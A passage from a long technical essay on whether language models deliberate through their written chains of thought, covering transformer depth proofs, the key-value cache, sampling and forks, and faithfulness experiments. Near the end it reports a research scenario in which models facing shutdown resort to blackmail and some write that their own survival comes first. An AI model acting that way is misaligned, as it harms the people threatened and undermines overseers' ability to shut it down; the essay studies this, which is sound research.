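### How the text serves as memory

The proofs describe working transformers, so they show what the network and the text each contribute. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer imitates a Turing machine, which follows a fixed table of rules as it moves a head along a tape, reading and writing one cell at a time. For each step, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's state, the symbol it writes and the direction the head moves. The text doesn't contain the tape, so to find the symbol under the head, the network adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up the symbol the machine wrote then.

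Finding the last visit to a cell is difficult because the head's position is the sum of its moves, while attention that weights all earlier tokens equally produces their average. If the head moves right, right and then left, it is at position 1 after one step and again after three, but the average moves are 1 and 1/3. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, which transformers already use to rescale their vectors. They pair each average with 1/i, where i is the number of steps so far, which gives (1, 1) and (1/3, 1/3). These vectors point in the same direction, so rescaling makes them identical. Their rescaling function φ satisfies φ(x/i, 1/i) = φ(x, 1) for any position x, so the network can recognise a return to the same cell by comparing the rescaled vectors.

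Li and colleagues' transformer simulates a circuit by writing one token for each gate. For example, a circuit with inputs a and b might compute "b and not a". If a is 0 and b is 1, the model first writes 1 as the value of "not a". On the next pass it reads that 1 together with b and writes 1 as the value of the whole circuit. Attention fetches the inputs of each gate, and the multilayer perceptron combines them. In Li and colleagues' words, writing a token back "resets the 'depth'" of the result to 0, because the next pass can use it like part of the question. A network with few layers can therefore work through a circuit of any depth. The network stores the circuit's wiring in the vectors that mark positions, and only the values of the gates go into the text.

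This division of labour partly supports the loop view, because solving a long problem requires both the rules held in the network and the state of the calculation held in the text. But a defender of the network view can reply, as with the whiteboard, that every operation in these proofs happens during a pass. The sampler contributes very little, because in these proofs it always picks the most probable token.

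### Training with and without the loop

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks. The first was to combine a list of random rearrangements of five items. The second was to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by p. Starting from 2 with p = 11 gives 2, 4, 5, 3, 9, 4. Cryptographers conjecture that, for suitable values of p, no parallel method is much faster than squaring one step at a time, although the primes in the experiment do not meet all of the conjecture's conditions. The third task was to work out the output of a random circuit. The fourth, adding numbers and keeping the remainder, served as a contrast because shallow networks can do it in parallel.

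Li and colleagues compared three ways of training models. Some models learned to give only the answer. Others learned to write the partial results and read them back on later passes. A third group, trained with what Li and colleagues call hints, learned to predict the same partial results at matching positions in the input but never read their predictions back. Models that write out their steps usually also receive more information during training, so any improvement might come from that information. The hinted models control for this because they received the same information without the loop.

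On the rearrangement task, models without a written chain were usually right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Only the models that read their partial results back did it well. They also did better than the hinted models on repeated squaring and on circuits, especially when the networks had few layers. With a written chain, a single layer was enough for repeated squaring. Shallow models with hints could add numbers well up to a reasonable length, as the theory predicts, but a written chain worked much better on long lists.

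These results are good evidence that feedback itself can improve performance. They do not show that depth explains every failure. Ten rounds of merging would be enough for 1,000 rearrangements, so a model may fail because training did not find that method. Li and colleagues also designed the chains. During testing, they supplied the correct chain up to each point and counted a success only if the model predicted every token in it. A commercial model has to generate its own steps, and might generate a chain that it does not use.

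### Whether the assumptions still stand

In October 2026, AI systems overturned a conjecture on which computer scientists had based many claims about hard problems. Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The conjecture concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. It held that any method needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables, but OpenAI published an algorithm that needs fewer.

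The theorems about written steps do not depend on that conjecture. They assume that TC<sup>0</sup> differs from NC<sup>1</sup>, or from larger classes such as P, which would mean that constant-depth circuits cannot solve some problems that ordinary programs solve quickly, such as tracking cups. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not give a constant-depth circuit for those problems.

Other AI proofs from the same autumn confirmed that certain problems are hard. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) welcomes a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and expects a proof of P ≠ NP itself before long. Neither result would settle whether TC<sup>0</sup> differs from NC<sup>1</sup>. In August, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) still listed even the weaker claim that TC<sup>0</sup> differs from P as unproved. No resolution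 of either question was known by early December, but results are arriving so quickly that this could soon change.

Merrill and Sabharwal show that about n written tokens are enough to recognise every context-free language only if a program can do so in roughly n<sup>2</sup> time. Context-free languages include the nested brackets of programming languages. The fastest method Merrill and Sabharwal cite takes as long as multiplying two n-by-n matrices. Aaronson reports a November proof that the exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so this method cannot get down to n<sup>2</sup>, though a different one might.

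If TC<sup>0</sup> turned out to equal NC<sup>1</sup>, a transformer with long enough vectors could track five cups in a single pass, and the case for written steps would have to rest on harder problems. But Li and colleagues show, without assuming that the two classes differ, that a transformer whose internal numbers have a fixed number of bits can solve only problems in AC<sup>0</sup> without written steps. AC<sup>0</sup> is a smaller class whose circuits lack majority gates. These circuits provably cannot track five cups, or even tell whether a sufficiently long string contains an odd number of 1s, but a transformer can do both with written steps.

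Real models use a fixed number of bits, typically 16 or 32, but that does not make the version without conjectures more useful. Sixteen bits are enough to count quite far, and Li and colleagues consider their 16-bit experiments closer to the version in which precision grows with log n.

The proofs also simplify the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses attention that splits its weight evenly among the best matches, and a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite more recent work on softmax attention, the graded kind used in actual models, including a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that a transformer with softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if it can write without limit. Actual models have a limited context, and one of 256,000 tokens has room for the orders after about 50,000 swaps at most, at five letters each. The proofs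 also don't show that training will find suitable parameters, only that they exist.

### Two routes from one pass to the next

The programs that run language models also keep a key-value cache. In each layer, attention turns every position's vector into a key, which indexes the information at that position, and a value, which carries the information. At a later position, attention forms a query, compares it with the stored keys and adds in the values whose keys match. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, liken a query to a question about what the text said earlier on the current subject. The cache saves the program from recomputing the keys and values on every pass, which would give the same results each time because of the mask.

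Sometimes the program does work them out again. Beckmann and Butlin explain that a conversation can move from one server to another, and that sending the cache takes a lot of resources. Instead, the new server usually builds a fresh cache by running the whole transcript through the network, which is called pre-filling. The network can process the tokens in parallel because they all already exist. The new cache is the same as the old one apart from small rounding differences.

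The cache and the chosen token carry information into later passes at different layers. If an 80-layer network computes a result in layer 60, later passes can use the cached result only in the last 20 layers. If the chosen token expresses the result, they can use it in all 80, because only the chosen token carries information from the last layer back to the first.

Wei and colleagues found almost no benefit from dots. Under Li and colleagues' theory, this is because dots carry no results back to the bottom layer. A model that tried to follow the cups one swap at a time while writing dots would use at least one more layer for each swap and soon run out of layers.

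### Whether passes share more than a transcript

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that very little connects one forward pass with the next. Beckmann and Butlin report that, of the entities associated with a language model, he considers only single forward passes and physical implementations of models plausible candidates for consciousness. Many philosophers hold that a person persists over time because memories, beliefs, desires and character carry over from one moment to the next. Birch argues that in a conversation with a language model, the only continuity comes from the transcript and an abstract similarity of weights, the network's parameters. He considers this far too little for an interlocutor to persist, and calls the character that users seem to be talking to a "persisting interlocutor illusion".

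Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much more than the transcript. Each layer computes attention in separate units called heads, and Beckmann and Butlin call each link between a head and an earlier position an "attention stream". For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 80 layers, they count 8 heads in each layer. At token 101 there are 100 earlier positions, which makes 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 streams, each carrying a vector of 128 numbers.

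Beckmann and Butlin also argue that some of what the streams carry resembles mental states. One example is the plan to end the couplet with "rabbit", which the streams carry forward as the model writes. They think this plan has the essential functions of an intention because it forms before the action, guides it and brings about what it represents.

The figure of 64,000 measures capacity. Beckmann and Butlin call the streams independent, but 100 tokens and a fixed set of weights determine every number in them, and attention may give many of them almost no weight. Birch is partly right, because anyone with the transcript and the weights could rebuild everything in the cache, as pre-filling does. But the plan to end with "rabbit" exists only once the network has processed the text, and it affects what the model writes, so the streams are a real connection between passes.

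Beckmann and Butlin's discussion of switching between models helps separate the role of the transcript from that of the weights. Suppose a different model takes over after "His hunger". It receives the words, builds its own cache, and might end the line with "a lifelong habit", so the transcript alone does not determine the plan. When the same model resumes on another server, however, pre-filling restores the plan to end with "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin allow two descriptions: either a new instance begins by reconstructing its predecessor's history, or a single instance continues and the server rebuilds its states. Birch could accept all of this and still deny that a rebuilt state is a persisting one. More facts about the cache would not settle this disagreement, which is about what persistence requires.

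The working definition of deliberation requires only that something carry the options and evaluations from one pass to the next; it does not mention consciousness or a persisting subject. On Birch's picture, only the text can carry them, since the weights do not change. So a deliberation must either fit into one pass or run through the transcript. Someone who accepts that picture and believes that models can deliberate at length is already close to the loop view, but those who share Birch's doubts could conclude that nothing in the system deliberates for longer than a single pass.

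Beckmann and Butlin's picture leaves more room for the network view. The network could form options during one pass and evaluate them during later ones without writing either down, because the streams would carry them. But each time a pass builds on an earlier result through the cache, the computation moves up at least one layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so a chain of more than 80 such steps would have to go through a chosen token somewhere. The streams may therefore be enough for a short deliberation, but a long one in which each comparison depends on the last also needs to pass through chosen tokens.

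Pre-filling creates a further difficulty for the network view. Suppose the driver's conversation moves to another server after the model has written all six lines about the shops. The network processes the lines again and gives "20" a high probability in line 2, but the "20" is already there and the sampler picks nothing. If deliberation is only the network's activity, the model seems to deliberate again about a route it has already chosen. Under the working definition it seems not to, because the evaluation no longer determines the conclusion. A defender of the network view could reply that the rerun also rebuilds internal states that will influence later text, as it does with the plan for "rabbit". This reply is good when the line is unfinished, but less convincing when the answer is already written.

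### Feedback without words

A loop can also escape the depth limit by feeding the network's final vector back in place of a token. Masked diffusion models start from a draft full of blanks and fill in several positions at a time. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) relates them to a "parallel chain of thought", which writes several symbols at each step. The cups example suits this method well, because the five letters in a row depend only on the swap and the row before, so six swaps need six rounds of writing instead of 30. The argument from depth therefore requires feedback but not words. The claim that the text is part of what deliberates is harder to extend to designs that feed back a vector, because a defender of the network view can count the vector's return as more of the network's own activity. A partly written draft lies outside the network, as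 a chain of thought does, so the two views still disagree about it.

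## What the sampler adds

After each pass, the sampler picks the one token that goes back to the lowest layer. In the theorems about written steps, it always picks the most probable token, but commercial systems usually pick at random, favoring more probable tokens. Either way, changing a single token can change the final answer.

### From scores to one token

Strictly speaking, a forward pass ends with a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

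p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub>/T</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub>/T</sup>,

where T is the temperature, a number that the developer or user sets. Suppose that a model planning the driver's route has written "H-" and that only three tokens have a realistic chance of coming next. P has a score of 2, Q has 1 and R has 0.

| Temperature | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
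| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The sampler then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks P if the number is below 0.665, Q if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and R if it is above 0.910. Changing the temperature makes the probabilities more or less equal but never changes their order. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 100%. Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest score.

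### What a pick passes on

Suppose the sampler draws Q. The next pass reads "H-Q", however likely Q was. Committing to Q helps the model write a coherent route. If the model predicted the first two stops at once, without basing the second on the first, it might put P in both places. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) addresses a similar problem in models that predict several tokens together. It adds a component that takes account of the token already picked when predicting the next one.

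Each sampled token also passes on very little information. A choice among 131,072 equally likely tokens carries 17 bits, because 2<sup>17</sup> = 131,072. A hidden state with a capacity of 40,960 bits can hold about 2,400 times as much. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) therefore describes putting reasoning into words as "lossy compression".

Even 17 bits is a maximum. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which *HARP* (2024) explains as the number of bits needed, on average, to resolve a prediction. For the driver's first stop at a temperature of 1, it is

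0.665 log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.665) + 0.245 log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.245) + 0.090 log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.090) ≈ 1.2 bits.

With greedy decoding, the sampler adds no information, since anyone with the text and the network could work out the token in advance. The token is still useful because it returns a result to the lowest layer.

According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), anything else the hidden state represented, such as a close second choice, "is discarded at the moment of decoding". The sampled token does not carry that information forward, but the key-value cache keeps much of what the network computed while producing the scores. A later pass could in principle detect from the cache that Q had a low probability, though only in its upper layers.

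### Whether chance matters

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, treats a language model as a fixed mapping from contexts to probabilities. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, a prompt has only one possible continuation. If "sat" is the most likely word after "The cat", the prompts "The cat" and "The cat sat" lead to the same text. With random sampling, a prompt can have many continuations. Højer argues that such a mapping reproduces regularities in its training data and does not reason in the strict sense. This argument applies equally to greedy decoding and random sampling.

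The loop runs in the same way under greedy decoding, so randomness is not essential to it. Greedy decoding also doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model without special training in reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it scored 71.8% with greedy decoding and 71.1% with random sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, it solved five (16.7%) with greedy decoding and an average of three (10.0%) with sampling. The difference is only two problems, so it may mean little.

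Models trained to write long chains of thought have more trouble without randomness. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that several such models often got stuck repeating themselves. They counted a response as stuck if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, this happened in 30% of responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, and in 4% of responses from the larger model. Higher temperatures largely prevented this repetition.

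To find out why, they trained a small transformer to search for a goal at the end of one of five paths and return to the start after each dead end. A perfect learner would have given the five paths equal probability. The transformer gave some paths slightly higher probability, and these differences persisted, so greedy decoding kept choosing the same one or two paths. The transformer reached the goal 44% of the time with greedy decoding and about 99% of the time with random sampling. When the training examples favoured paths not yet tried, greedy decoding succeeded every time. In this task, randomness made up for a fault that better training could remove, and Pipis and colleagues call temperature a "stopgap".

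Randomness is harder to remove during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now the standard way to train reasoning models, a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. With greedy decoding, the model would make the same attempt every time, so there would be nothing to compare. *TARPO* (2026) describes a similar problem with designs that feed back a vector instead of a token, since these are deterministic and explore too little.

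### Tokens at which the answer forks

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured how much depends on individual picks in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question, then went back to each position in the answer and tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them. For each token they generated 30 continuations and recorded the final answers. The spread of answers at position t is

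o<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>w</sub> p(w) R<sub>t,w</sub>,

where p(w) is the probability of token w at that position and R<sub>t,w</sub> is the spread of final answers when w stands there. A sudden change in o<sub>t</sub> marks a fork. The method takes about a million tokens per question, so they analysed only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

In one example, the model had to name an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia" as the 34th token. From then on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. Greedy decoding produced this text, so random sampling did not cause the mistake. Some less obvious tokens also changed the most likely answer. In one arithmetic problem, it depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or "by".

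Forks were more common in some tasks than in others. At least one sudden change occurred in 63% of the questions about joining the last letters of names, 43% of multiple-choice exam questions, 27% of GSM8K problems and none of the coin-flip questions.

Bigelow and colleagues compare this with a slip of the tongue. Someone who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel, but says "hole", will probably not change the story to fit, whereas a language model might. They suggest that people usually have an intention before they speak, while models decide as they go. The couplet ending in "rabbit" shows that this contrast is overstated for at least one newer model.

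Evidence also suggests that a network represents several possible outcomes before a fork. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used a linear formula to predict the distribution of final answers from a small Llama model's hidden states partway through a response. The predictions were better than those based on another model's hidden states for the same text, so the Llama model's states contained relevant information that was hard to get from the words alone.

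In one problem about the price of a book, the model concluded that the seller made a 3% loss, when the correct answer was a 3% profit. Zur and colleagues tried to steer it towards the correct answer by adding a vector to its hidden states. This worked fairly often until the model wrote that it would calculate the "loss", and hardly ever afterwards. They analysed only a few problems this way, but the pattern is what we would expect if the network can still reach different answers until a token rules some of them out.

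### The minority of tokens that training changes

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, calculated the entropy of more than a million tokens in Qwen3-8B's chains of thought. Over half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.693, so about four in five tokens were less uncertain than a coin toss. High-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "wait", which begin a new step or change direction, while low-entropy tokens tended to finish a word or a formula.

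Wang and colleagues then trained models by reinforcement learning on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-32B scored 56.7% on the 2025 AIME after this training, compared with 45.6% after training on all tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way, and training it on the other 80% made it much worse.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, swapped tokens between a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. The base model wrote most of each response, and the trained model supplied a token only where the two models' probabilities differed substantially. About 38 such tokens per response raised the base model's score on the 2024 AIME from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. In the other direction, about 29 tokens from the base model lowered the trained model's score to 8%. Many of the swapped tokens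 would seem interchangeable to a human reader.

It matters which token goes in at these positions. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found that the trained model's preferred token was, on average, about the second choice of the base model. Random substitutes from the base model's top 20 did not help. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison on 120 AIME problems:

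| How the base model's text was changed | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No change | 10.0% |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagreed | 14.7% |
| The trained model's top token wherever the two models disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model writes everything | 19.3% |

The fourth method changed only about 4% of tokens, but the responses became nearly twice as long. One early word can alter everything the base model writes afterwards.

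Entropy is an imperfect guide to these positions. If one token has a probability of 60% and 400 others have 0.1% each, the entropy is 3.07 nats, over four times that of a coin toss, even though one token is far more likely than any other. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the gap between the top two probabilities, although it does not show that this finds forks better. A choice between two almost equally likely tokens may also be unimportant. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", and recommends generating continuations to see whether the choice affects the outcome.

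### Comparing several runs

Random sampling lets a model produce different answers to the same question. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, uses this variety by generating several chains of thought and returning the most common final answer. It needs random sampling because greedy decoding would produce the same chain every time. It also works only when answers are short enough to match exactly.

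Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) went further in *Tree of Thoughts*, where a program searches among partly finished solutions. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, a solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). The program worked as follows:

1. It asked GPT-4 to propose possible first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
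2. It asked GPT-4 three times whether each set of remaining numbers could reach 24, with "sure", "maybe" and "impossible" as the permitted answers.
3. It kept the five best candidates and repeated the process from each of them.

Tree of Thoughts tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A search that kept the five most promising partial solutions at each step solved 74% of the games. A single chain of thought solved 4%, and a majority vote over 100 chains solved 9%. About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first step, when GPT-4 had written something like "4 + 9" and could not undo it.

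Tree of Thoughts as a whole meets the working definition of deliberation, but no single run of the model does. In the Game of 24, the model rated different candidates in separate runs and the program ranked them, so if anything deliberated, it included more than one loop.

Newer reasoning models do much of this comparison within one run. They try an approach, abandon it and start again, and the failed attempt stays in the context where later passes can read it. Voting is still used, as in *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which writes one greedy chain, branches off where the model was unsure, and takes a majority vote over the branches. *Thoughtbubbles* (2025) puts branching inside the network, whose layers can create extra copies of a token's hidden state and process them in parallel. So a model can compare options without an outside program, and perhaps without a sampler.

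### A connection, a decision or a bottleneck

If the sampler only connects one pass of the network to the next, something else should be able to replace it, and experiments partly confirm this. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports on models that stored each intermediate result of a multiplication in a single vector instead of several digits. The models fed this vector back into the network without sampling and kept most of their ability. Forks are compatible with this view of the sampler, since passing a different token to the next pass would also change the outcome.

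Forks are decision points in the text, but the sampler does not make the decisions by itself. It selects tokens without regard to their meaning. When it draws Q at 24.5%, the choice depends on a random number even though P has the higher score, whereas in deliberation the evaluation should determine the conclusion. Greedy decoding removes that problem, but then the sampler only takes the largest number, the kind of selection that Sloman calls proto-deliberative. Most of the credit in the swapping experiments also belongs to the network, because the benefit came from the trained network's preferences and disappeared with random substitutes.

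A stronger case for the sampler is that it acts as a bottleneck, forcing a result into a form later passes can reuse. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a task in which a model applies one operation after another to a stored state. When the model carried the state forward only as a hidden vector, it scored between 0.01 and 0.06 after more than two steps. With the state tied to discrete tokens, one version of the model scored 1.00 at every depth tested. This is probably because small errors accumulate in a vector, while picking a token rounds them off. If the network's result for the driver's first tour is slightly off but "20" still has the highest score, greedy decoding passes on exactly "20".

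Reasoning tokens need not be words. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) uses abstract tokens instead, and proposes that these can make reasoning as efficient as vectors do. But restricting reasoning to tokens is not always an advantage. Xu and Sato (2025) prove in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that feeding back hidden states allows more efficient parallel computation than writing tokens one at a time.

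The bottleneck reading therefore gives the loop view modest support. In an ordinary language model, the sampler turns an approximate result into a definite one that stays the same however many passes read it. A defender of the network view can reply that this rounding helps whatever is deliberating but isn't part of the deliberation, much as a calculator's display helps the person using it.

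## Whether the written steps do the reasoning

A sampled token contributes to later reasoning only if later passes use it, and they could ignore every written step. Researchers test this by changing the written steps and checking whether the answer changes. The steps tend to matter most on problems that a model cannot solve in a single pass. On easier questions, models often keep writing after their answer is settled.

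### What changing the text can show

When a model writes the totals 20, 27 and 31 and then recommends H-P-Q-R-H, there are three ways the totals could relate to the answer:

- Later passes read the totals, and the answer depends on their values.
- The network had already settled on that tour, perhaps by heading for the nearest shop each time, and the totals are decoration.
- The network compares the tours in its hidden states as it writes. The extra tokens give it room to do this, but a row of dots would work just as well.

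A single chain can combine these, since some lines may matter and others may not. The main experimental methods should affect the answer differently in each case:

| Change to the chain | Model uses the content | Model had already settled | Only the extra tokens help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short and ask for the answer | often changes | stays the same | often changes |
| Insert an error | often changes | stays the same | stays the same |
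| Reword it | stays the same | stays the same | stays the same |
| Replace it with filler | often changes | stays the same | stays the same |
| Go back to one sentence, get the model to write a different one, and let it continue | changes if the sentence matters | stays the same | stays the same |

Rewording tests for something else: whether particular word choices work as a code that later passes can read and people cannot.

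An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. If a model gives the same answer after researchers cut its chain short, it did not need the remaining steps, but it might still have relied on them if they had been there. Similarly, someone who can add 5, 4, 3 and 8 mentally may still read the total off a notepad. A changed answer shows that the text had an effect but, as Boman (2026) points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, it does not show that the altered stage was the only cause, because the stages interact.

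### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the written reasoning of a model with 175 billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections, writing about four sentences of reasoning each time. In one test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

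In one question, 30% of an imaginary people owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. In the original chain, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, the correct answer. When the mistaken sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67%.

The table shows results for five of the collections. The last two columns give, roughly, the share of answers that differed from the original, averaged over the places where the researchers made the change.

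| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

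The model relied heavily on its chains for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. But relying on a chain did not always improve accuracy. On the logic questions, the chain often determined the answer but barely raised accuracy, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

On all eight tasks, errors changed more answers than cuts did. Perhaps the model sometimes followed steps it didn't need. But it also rewrote the rest of the chain after each error, which adds random variation.

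Rewording the earlier sentences hardly affected accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code. Replacing the whole chain with dots removed its benefit.

On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues also tested addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, and found that models changed their answers less often when the models were larger or the sums were easier. This is probably because a more capable model can answer more questions without the written steps.

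### When dots are enough

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that transformers can learn to use a row of dots before the answer to help solve a problem. The main task was to decide whether a list contained three numbers whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of ten. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. On lists of twelve three-digit numbers, a small transformer with four layers got every problem right with the dots and 66% right without them, which was close to chance.

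Dots help here because the problem splits into independent parts. At each dot, the network can add one pair of items in one layer and look for a matching third item in the next. To check that some of the computation happened at the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze most of a trained network and retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots.

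The models needed special training to use the dots. Half of their training examples had dots, and the other half had written chains that worked through the sums of pairs. Models trained only on examples with dots did no better than models without dots. Models also failed to learn the skill from written chains in which each step depended on the one before. Pfau and colleagues thought that ordinary text might contain too few examples of parallel reasoning, in which the steps don't depend on one another, for language models to learn the skill.

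Some newer models have learned to benefit from filler anyway. Greenblatt found this in closed models, and *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found it in two open ones, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less. Another large open model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on one task and not at all on addition.

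Because these models are open, Brauer and colleagues could decode their hidden states. One task was to add two factual numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The first number tended to appear at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

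They also tested whether the model used what was stored at those positions. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the key-value cache at the dots from one question to the other. With 100 dots, the answer to the question the cache came from typically rose from the 96th most likely token to the 11th, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

So better accuracy does not prove that a model used the meaning of what it wrote. These results fit the network view better than the loop view, because the useful information passes through the cache and the dots contain no information about the problem. But dots add no layers, so they cannot replace a long chain of dependent steps. Brauer and colleagues also saw that with dots, the model's hidden states looked like a single pass spread over more positions, while with written steps, each result appeared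 just before the model wrote it. They made this comparison visually, on a single task.

### The sentences that steer a chain

Cutting a chain short can hide the importance of an early sentence. If a model decides to use a certain formula but needs another page to apply it, a forced answer will probably be wrong both before and after that decision. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this problem by letting the model finish. At each sentence S in a chain, they generated 100 continuations that kept S and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence there. They then compared the final answers, using only the new sentences that differed enough from S in meaning. The importance of S is

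importance(S) = Σ<sub>a</sub> q(a) log(q(a)/p(a)),

where p(a) is the share of continuations with S that end in answer a, and q(a) is the share without it. This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when S makes no difference. If a sentence raised the share of correct answers from 20% to 80%, and every wrong answer was the same, its importance would be 0.2 log(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 0.83.

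One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by counting four binary digits for each of the five digits, which leads to 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. Over the next few sentences, the share of continuations that reached the correct answer fell. In its 13th sentence the model switched to converting the number to decimal, and the share rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model then wrote that this conflicted with 20, checked its work and found the mistake. When the researchers forced an answer straight after the 13th sentence, the model still got it wrong, so that method would have missed the turning point.

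Across 20 chains, sentences in which the model planned or expressed doubt, including those where it backtracked, had more influence than sentences in which it calculated or recalled facts. Bogdan and colleagues call the influential sentences thought anchors. They resemble the single-token forks that Bigelow and colleagues found, but each is a complete step with a recognisable function. They also fit the argument from depth, since a plan or a doubt determines what the model considers next. The study used only ten mathematics problems and mainly one model of 14 billion parameters.

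*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that experiments that edit a chain of thought by hand can underestimate the effect of the text. In its fictional scenario, a model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and some models respond with blackmail. The researchers added sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns to the chain. Sentences they had written themselves or taken from other chains changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point in the chain had much larger effects, and in some cases blackmail stopped completely. This suggests that experiments with artificial errors, including Lanham and colleagues', may make written steps look less important than they are.

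The same scenario shows that a prominent sentence can have little influence on a model's decision. Models sometimes wrote that their own survival came first. Macar and colleagues regenerated the text until this idea no longer appeared anywhere in the chain, which took only a few attempts, and found that removing it had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. The stated motive may therefore have been a rationalisation, although Macar and colleagues do not regard their result as proof.

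### Building a tally in writing

Some problems require a model to combine many small pieces of evidence. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. A typical series had 40 letters, 22 of one kind and 18 of the other. Keeping a running difference solves the task:

z<sub>i</sub> = z<sub>i−1</sub> + x<sub>i</sub>,

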